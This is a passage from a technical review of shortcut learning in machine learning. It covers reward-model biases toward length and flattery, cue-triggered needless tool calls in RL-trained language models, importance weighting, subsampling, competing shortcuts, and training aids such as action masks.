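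On RM-Bench, a set of test comparisons with subtle differences in content and style, an ordinary reward model's scores correlated strongly with length and less strongly with tone and flattery. PRISM's correlations with all three were close to zero. Its overall accuracy improved less, reaching 71.0% on RM-Bench, compared with 70.1% for the best alternative, and 87.8% on another benchmark, RewardBench, compared with 87.0%. At RM-Bench's hardest level, PRISM scored only 46.9%, below the 50% expected from guessing between two responses, while one alternative reached 53.0%. A score below chance suggests that something in those comparisons still misled the model.

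The penalty also discourages correlations that exist for good reasons. If a thorough answer has to be longer, the scores of a model that rewards thoroughness will correlate with length, and the penalty will discourage this. Ye and colleagues had GPT-4o rate helpfulness and creativity as well as flattery, and a good reward model's scores should arguably correlate with helpfulness. A tie avoids this problem because it varies the cue while holding quality fixed.

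Language models trained with PRISM's scores won more comparisons against GPT-4 than those trained with an ordinary reward model, even after adjusting for length. This is evidence that the benefit carries over from the reward model to the policy.

### Cues that trigger tools

Reinforcement learning can also use a reward that checks the answer automatically, such as whether a maths solution is correct. This reward doesn't depend on annotators' tastes, but a policy can still learn shortcuts in the steps that lead to the answer. Yang and colleagues studied this in Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a language model that could search the web or run Python code. They trained it on 500 factual questions, for which searching helps, and 500 maths problems, for which code helps. Every factual question also contained an irrelevant cue, and they did a separate training run for each cue.

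The researchers then added the cue to maths problems. The table shows the increase, in percentage points, in the share of problems on which the model searched the web. The training problems came from DeepMath, and GSM8K contains easier problems that the model had not trained on.

| Cue | DeepMath | GSM8K | DeepMath, with necessity reward | GSM8K, with necessity reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction to put the answer between tags | 21.7 | 9.5 | 0.0 | 0.3 |
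| Label resembling a web index entry | 19.9 | 39.2 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| The word "reference" in brackets | 7.7 | 20.1 | 0.2 | 0.1 |

In the most extreme case, the model searched the web on 40.1% of GSM8K problems with the cue and 0.9% without it. Its accuracy was almost the same, at 83.0% with the cue and 84.4% without it.

The opposite arrangement had little effect. When the maths problems contained cues associated with programming, such as the header of a code notebook, needless code on factual questions did not rise comparably. Yang and colleagues attribute this to the model not having learned a newly successful use of Python that it could associate with the cues. During training, its accuracy rose from about 45% to 75% on factual questions but stayed between 45% and 50% on maths. If they are right, an agent would become more vulnerable to such shortcuts as it gets better at using a tool. But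 the evidence comes from only two tools, which differ in many other ways.

The content of the cue also mattered, as it did in the experiments with text features of different strengths. When the researchers put the programming cues on the factual questions, which the model did learn, the cues raised needless searches by at most 3.5 points.

They also varied how often the tag instruction accompanied a factual question. On DeepMath, the instruction raised searches by 21.7 points when the correlation was perfect, 12.1 points at 90% and 11.7 at 80%. At 70% the effect was zero, and at 60% and 50% it was no more than 2.1 points. The formula for rebalanced data predicts a gradual decline instead of this sudden drop. The drop may be a feature of reinforcement learning or may be due to chance, since each level had only one training run.

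### Scoring each tool call

The necessity reward in the table's last two columns adds a second score. Another language model, GPT-5 Nano, receives the question, the tool's name and the policy's input to the tool. It judges whether a competent model could have answered without the tool, and if so the policy loses 0.5 points. A correct answer earns 1 point, so one needless search reduces the total to 0.5, and two reduce it to no more than a wrong answer earns without any.

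This reward leaves the cue in the prompt, where it still perfectly predicts during training which questions call for a search. But the policy now receives feedback on its decision to search, whereas the ordinary reward covers only the answer and does not penalize a needless search.

The effect of the cue almost disappeared, and accuracy on maths stayed about the same or improved. The policy may have learned when to search, but a simpler explanation is that the judge's penalties made it search less in general. In training, the cue appeared only on factual questions, so the judge never assessed a search on a maths problem that contained it. The penalties it gave when the cue was present must have been for searches on factual questions that it considered answerable from memory. Yang and colleagues report the reward's effect only on maths problems, where a policy that never searched would get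 the same result. A test on factual questions that do require a search would separate the two explanations.

All the tool experiments used the same model, 1,000 training questions and 30 training steps, with one random seed per condition. The reward also depends on the judge, so a judge that classified a search as necessary whenever the prompt mentioned a web index would reward the same shortcut.

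## Why do shortcuts survive these measures?

A policy can keep following a shortcut after developers try to withhold it from training. Giving extra weight to examples where the shortcut fails may lose its effect during training, or the policy may switch to a second shortcut. The network may never have learned the core feature, or may have learned it without using it. An aid that prevents mistakes during training may leave the policy unable to avoid them by itself.

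### How weights fade

A large network can usually fit every training example, including the exceptions, and all the losses are then close to zero whatever their weights.

Byrd and Lipton (2018), in *What is the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning?*, trained image networks to tell cats from dogs, using 5,000 photographs of each. They gave one class up to 256 times the weight of the other. Early in training, the weights strongly affected how many test images the networks labelled as dogs, but after 1,000 passes through the data, most weightings had no distinguishable effect. On a given test image, an average of 82% of the differently weighted models agreed, compared with 78% of networks that differed only in their random starting values. The 82% is based on majority votes over nine networks, which removes some random variation, so the two figures are not strictly comparable. *Understand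 the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning on Dataset Shift* (2025) repeated several of these experiments and reached the same conclusion.

These experiments weighted whole classes, but the same arithmetic applies to groups. When an example has a large margin m, its logistic loss is close to e^(−m). Multiplying the loss by k gives

ke^(−m) = e^(−(m − ln k))

so a weight of k has the same effect as lowering the margin by ln k. For a weight of 256, this is about 5.5, which matters a great deal when margins are around 5 and very little when they are around 500. Logistic loss never quite reaches zero, so the margins keep growing and the weight matters less and less. In the limit, a linear classifier approaches the max-margin solution, which depends on the training examples but not on their weights. Xu, Ye and Ruan (2021), in *Understanding the role of importance weighting for deep learning*,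 give a formal account of this effect that also covers weights adjusted during training.

Weights fade under squared error too, which many robot policies use. Zhai, Dan and colleagues (2022), in *Understanding Why Generalized Reweighting Does Not Improve Over ERM*, prove this for linear models with more inputs than training examples:

1. Each step of gradient descent changes the model's parameters by a sum of the training inputs, each multiplied by its error and its weight.
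2. The parameters can therefore move only in directions that combine the training inputs, whatever the weights.
3. If the inputs are linearly independent, exactly one point that the parameters can reach in this way fits every example perfectly.
4. Any weighting that brings the training error to zero must end at that point.

Suppose a driving policy should output 1 (brake) in two recorded frames. In the ordinary frame, the core feature is 1 and the shortcut is 3. In the exception, the core feature is 1, the shortcut is −3, and a third input, glare on the lens, happens to be 3 instead of 0. Starting from zero, training ends with parameters of about 0.36 for the core feature, 0.21 for the shortcut and 0.43 for the glare. These give an output of exactly 1 in both frames, but in a new exception without glare the output is about −0.29 instead of 1. Counting the original exception 100 times would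 change how the parameters develop during training but not their final values.

The proof also covers methods that change the weights during training, such as group DRO, as long as the weights settle at positive values. In a demonstration with six images of handwritten digits, ordinary training, fixed weights and group DRO all reached the same parameters. Zhai and colleagues extend the result to very wide networks, which behave almost like linear models. They acknowledge that ordinary networks may behave differently and that the result assumes very long training.

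### Memorising the exceptions

A larger network has more ways to memorise exceptions. In *An Investigation of Why Overparameterization Exacerbates Spurious Correlations*, Sagawa, Raghunathan and colleagues (2020) varied the size of models trained with extra weight on rare groups. On CelebA, where blond men are rare, the narrowest network still made mistakes on its training data but reached a worst-group accuracy of 74.4%. Wide networks that fitted every training example had higher average accuracy, but their worst-group accuracy fell below 40%. On Waterbirds, worst-group accuracy was 73.4% for a small model and at most 57.6% for models large enough to fit every training example.

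In simulations, making the model larger no longer did harm when the researchers replaced the shortcut with noise, so the shortcut was responsible. It also did no harm when all groups were the same size.

One proposed explanation is that training favours solutions with small parameters, and each memorised example makes the parameters larger. In the brake light recording, a policy that uses the light must memorise the 20 frames in which the light is wrong, while one that uses an obstacle detector with a 3% error rate must memorise 30. Weighting the frames changes neither number, so training would still favour the light.

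Subsampling does change them. Cutting each group to ten frames leaves 40 frames. Predicting from the light gets 20 of these wrong, while using the detector gets about one wrong. On CelebA, a large network trained on a balanced 3.4% of the data reached 84.9% worst-group accuracy, with about the same average accuracy as the narrow network trained with weights. Byrd and Lipton also found that removing examples changed a network's predictions where weighting them did not.

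Sagawa and colleagues prove a version of this for linear models. The size of the parameters grows with the number of exceptions if the model uses the shortcut, and with the total number of examples if it uses a noisy core feature. When at most one example in 2,001 is an exception and the model has enough noise inputs, its worst-group accuracy is at most one third. In a comparable case without noise inputs, a weighted model's worst-group accuracy is above three quarters.

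### Keeping the weights effective

One remedy is to stop training before the effect of the importance weights fades. Developers typically fine-tune BERT for three or four passes through the data, but Byrd and Lipton found that extreme weights took more than 100 passes to lose their effect. *A Short Survey on Importance Weighting for Machine Learning* (2024) likewise reports that weights can matter when training length is limited, because they affect the margin. However, the strength of their effect then depends on when training stops.

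A penalty on large parameters keeps the margins from growing indefinitely. In Byrd and Lipton's experiments, such a penalty restored some of the effect of the example weights. Dropout, which randomly switches off parts of the network but does not limit the size of its parameters, restored none. Zhai and colleagues prove that the penalty makes little difference unless it noticeably worsens the fit to the training data. For very wide networks trained with squared error, if the training loss still falls below ε, the network's outputs differ from those of ordinary training by at most order √ε.

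A shortcut can also survive if developers choose the penalty strength that gives the lowest test error on in-distribution data. *Spurious Correlations in High Dimensional Regression* (2025) measures reliance on a background by replacing the object in the input and checking whether the output still follows the original label. It proves that reducing this reliance can increase in-distribution error, so the penalty strength with the lowest error may be one that preserves the shortcut.

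Another option is a loss that falls more slowly as the margin grows. If the loss is 1/m^α for large margins, then

k/m^α = 1/(m/k^(1/α))^α

With α = 1, a weight of 4 has the same effect as dividing the margin by 4, however large the margin becomes. Zhai and colleagues cite a proof that such losses make a linear classifier's final solution depend on the weights. The same distinction applies to methods that adjust a classifier's scores to favour small groups. Adding a constant to a score affects only the course of training, but multiplying the score by a constant also affects the final solution.

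Newer work explores other changes to training. *SpurCon* (2026), a method for medical images, uses three group-based weights in a contrastive loss, which trains a network to represent matching examples similarly. In its tests on artificial data, worst-group accuracy depended mainly on one of these weights. *Large Learning Rates Simultaneously Achieve Robustness to Spurious Correlations and Compressibility* (2025) proposes larger gradient descent steps. *Thumb on the Scale* (2025) studies how to weight the loss when retraining only the last layer, which has fewer parameters for memorising examples.

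All this evidence comes from classifiers and linear models. Wen and colleagues did improve a driving policy by placing weights on frames where the expert changed action, so weights can help in practice, perhaps because the driving network never fitted every frame exactly.

### One shortcut replaces another

When one shortcut is withheld, training still reduces the loss, and a second shortcut may be easier to learn than the core feature. Adding a second cue to the two-feature model shows how this happens. Suppose the core feature has size 1, the brake light has size 3 and the second cue has size 2, and all three agree with the right action throughout training. Gradient descent makes their contributions proportional to the squares of their sizes, 1, 9 and 4. The table gives the contributions once the total margin is 4.

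| Training input | Core feature | Brake light | Second cue | Margin if only the second cue reverses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everything visible | 0.29 | 2.57 | 1.14 | 1.7 |
| Brake light masked | 0.80 | – | 3.20 | −2.4 |

Masking the light nearly triples the contributions of both the core feature and the second cue. If the second cue reversed, the original policy would still act correctly because the light would outweigh that cue, but the masked policy would fail.

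In *A Whac-A-Mole Dilemma*, Li, Evtimov and colleagues (2023) found that reducing image classifiers' reliance on one shortcut increased their reliance on others, as happened with hair colour and earrings in Khani and Liang's lipstick classifier. They found this on ImageNet and on UrbanCars, a dataset they built in which the task is to recognise a car's body type, and the background and a second object are both shortcuts. Each of the two classes in UrbanCars has 4,000 training images, so class imbalance cannot explain the results on that dataset.

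Rebalancing can fail for a similar reason. Suppose two cues, the background and a second object, each match the class in 95% of 4,000 images, and their mismatches are independent. Both cues then match in 3,610 images, only one matches in 380, and neither matches in 10. If a developer balances the data for the background alone, the second object still indicates the right class 95% of the time. To balance both cues, the developer would have to give each of the 10 images 361 times the weight of an image in the largest group, and a large network could memorise those 10.

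Competition between shortcuts can also reduce reliance on a strong one. *MiMu* (2025) trained models on ImageNet images with a background cue, a watermark or both. Models trained with the background cue performed worst, those trained with the watermark performed better, and those trained with both usually fell in between. Similarly, adding the second cue to the two-feature model lowers the brake light's share of the margin from 90% to 64%. Reliance on one cue may therefore fall only because another has replaced it, so a developer needs a crossed test for each cue before and after any change.

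### Handling several shortcuts together

Li and colleagues propose Last Layer Ensemble, which combines several final layers, and report that it reduces reliance on multiple shortcuts without increasing reliance on any of them.

Zheng and Makar (2022), in *Causally motivated multi-shortcut identification & removal*, address cases where a developer has many labels for each example and does not know which ones matter. In their main illustration, a classifier detects an eye disease in photographs of the retina, and the labels include the patient's age and sex and the type of camera. The method works as follows:

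1. Discard any label that is independent of the disease once the other labels are known.
2. Train a network to predict the remaining labels from the image. On separate data, discard any label about which these predictions give no information once the disease and the other labels are known.
3. Shuffle the diagnoses among the patients, which breaks their link with the labels, and train a second classifier to tell real pairings from shuffled ones.
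4. Weight each real example by the second classifier's odds that it is shuffled. A combination that is four times as common after shuffling gets a weight of 4.
5. Train the disease classifier with these weights and an additional penalty on reliance on the shortcuts.

A diet high in sugar, for example, may cause the disease but probably has no separate effect on the image, so the second step should remove it. The type of camera does affect the image, so the method keeps it if it is also linked to the diagnosis. Discarding irrelevant labels makes the weighting easier. With two diagnoses, going from ten yes-or-no labels to two reduces the number of groups from 2,048 to eight. But the data must still cover the combinations of diagnosis and relevant labels, and the method cannot correct for a cue that nobody labelled.

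*Shortcut Learning in In-Context Learning* (2024), a survey of language models that learn a task from examples in the prompt, lists the interaction between shortcuts as an open problem. The survey notes that the problem is harder when the shortcuts are unknown. Tie training could help in that case.

### Core features that are unlearned or unused

A policy that fails when a shortcut breaks may not represent the core feature, or may represent it but give it too little weight. Gradient starvation suggests that the policy often hasn't learned the core feature.

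Izmailov, Kirichenko and colleagues (2022), in *On Feature Learning in the Presence of Spurious Correlations*, provide evidence that networks often learn the core feature but don't use it. They trained image and text classifiers with different methods, then retrained the last layer, as in Deep Feature Reweighting, to test whether the earlier layers had learned the core feature. Networks trained in the ordinary way did almost as well on this test as networks trained with methods designed to protect rare groups. Architecture and pretraining made a large difference.

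Networks learned good features without strong regularisation, although group DRO needs it to improve performance on the worst group. Both findings can hold if regularisation mainly affects how the network uses its features and has less effect on which features it learns.

Pretraining may explain part of the disagreement with the theory of gradient starvation. The proofs concern networks that start with small random parameters and have to learn the core feature while the shortcut is already reducing the loss. A pretrained network may have learned the core feature beforehand.

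The number of exceptions also matters. Deep Feature Reweighting assumes that a network has learned both the core feature and the shortcut, but LaBonte and Muthukumar point out that theory does not yet support this assumption. In their simulations, it held only when exceptions were common enough, and more neurons learned the core feature when there were more exceptions.

Their simplified model of one neuron also predicts how long the core feature takes to overtake the shortcut. If λ is the share of exceptions and w₀ is the initial weight on the core feature, the time is

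log(√γ / w₀) / (2λ(1 − λ)γ), where γ = log((1 − λ)/λ)

Time here means the step size multiplied by the number of steps since the shortcut's weight settled. With an initial weight of 0.01 and a step size of 0.05, the core feature overtakes the shortcut after about 250 steps if 10% of examples are exceptions, 1,200 steps if 1% are, and 8,100 steps if 0.1% are. After 1,000 steps, the core feature would therefore outweigh the shortcut only in the first case. The model leaves out interactions between neurons, so these numbers are only illustrative.

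Retraining the last layer on balanced data can distinguish the two cases. If worst-group accuracy rises sharply, the network had the core feature but was not using it, and the retraining also fixes the problem. *Whitening Improves Robustness to Spurious Correlations in Linear Probes* suggests rescaling the activations before training the new layer so that all directions vary equally, which removes the advantage a large shortcut gets from its size.

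If accuracy stays low after the last layer is retrained, that layer may have had too little data, or the earlier layers may have discarded the core feature. Retraining from an earlier layer would test whether the feature was discarded. If that also fails, the network has probably not learned the feature, and the developer has to change how the earlier layers learn, for example by hiding the shortcut from the start, adding examples where the shortcut gives the wrong answer, or starting from a better pretrained network.

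Retraining the last layer leaves the shortcut in the rest of the network, just as probes could still detect the cue after task scrubbing. Further training on the original data could therefore make the network rely on the shortcut again.

### When a training aid does the work

A policy may also do well in training because an aid prevents its mistakes. The clearest recent example involves masking a policy's actions rather than its input features. In many games, most actions are invalid at any given moment. An action mask sets the probability of invalid actions to zero, so the policy chooses only among valid ones.

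Zabounidis, Siegelmann and colleagues (2026), in *Overcoming Valid Action Suppression in Unmasked Policy Gradient Algorithms*, studied such masks in Craftax, a survival game with 43 actions, of which typically five to eight are valid. The descend action works only on a staircase but is necessary for progress. Without masks, the agent learns that descending is useless almost everywhere, and the parameters that make it less likely there also make it less likely on staircases the agent has not yet reached. The probability of descending on a staircase fell from about 0.023, its value under random choice, to below 0.0001 within 50 million frames. With masks, it stayed above 0.1.

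But the masks also removed the need to learn where an action is valid. Invalid actions had zero probability and contributed no gradient, so nothing in training taught the network to distinguish a staircase from a corridor for judging validity. The researchers added a validity predictor, trained on the true masks, to some agents. They tested each agent trained with masks twice, once with the true masks and once with masks predicted by its own network. The table gives the average reward per episode for one of their three network designs. The agent trained without masks used none in either test.

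| Training | True masks | Predicted masks |
|---|---|---|
| No masks | 43.9 | 43.9 |
| Masks only | 45.6 | −0.9 |
| Masks and a standard validity predictor | 45.0 | 21.2 |
| Masks and a policy-weighted validity predictor | 48.8 | 43.2 |

The score of −0.9 exaggerates the failure because those agents had never trained a validity predictor, so the predicted masks were meaningless and could have blocked useful actions. The policy's own probabilities are more direct evidence. Before masking, agents trained with masks alone gave descending a probability of 0.3 to 0.5 where it was invalid. Without the mask, they would have wasted many of their moves there.

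The policy-weighted predictor weights errors more heavily when they would change the agent's choices more. It predicted whether actions were valid with 99% accuracy, and the agent kept most of its reward when predicted masks replaced the true ones. However, an agent that learned the same kind of predictor but trained without action masks did about as well with predicted masks. Training with masks mainly sped up early learning, and the predictor let the agent act without the true masks.

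Input masks carry a similar risk if developers remove them after training. A policy that never saw the brake light during training could not learn to ignore it, so it might respond to the light arbitrarily. *CIVIL* reduces this risk with a second training phase that uses the full images. A developer who plans to remove an aid therefore has to test the policy without it, even if the policy performs perfectly with it.
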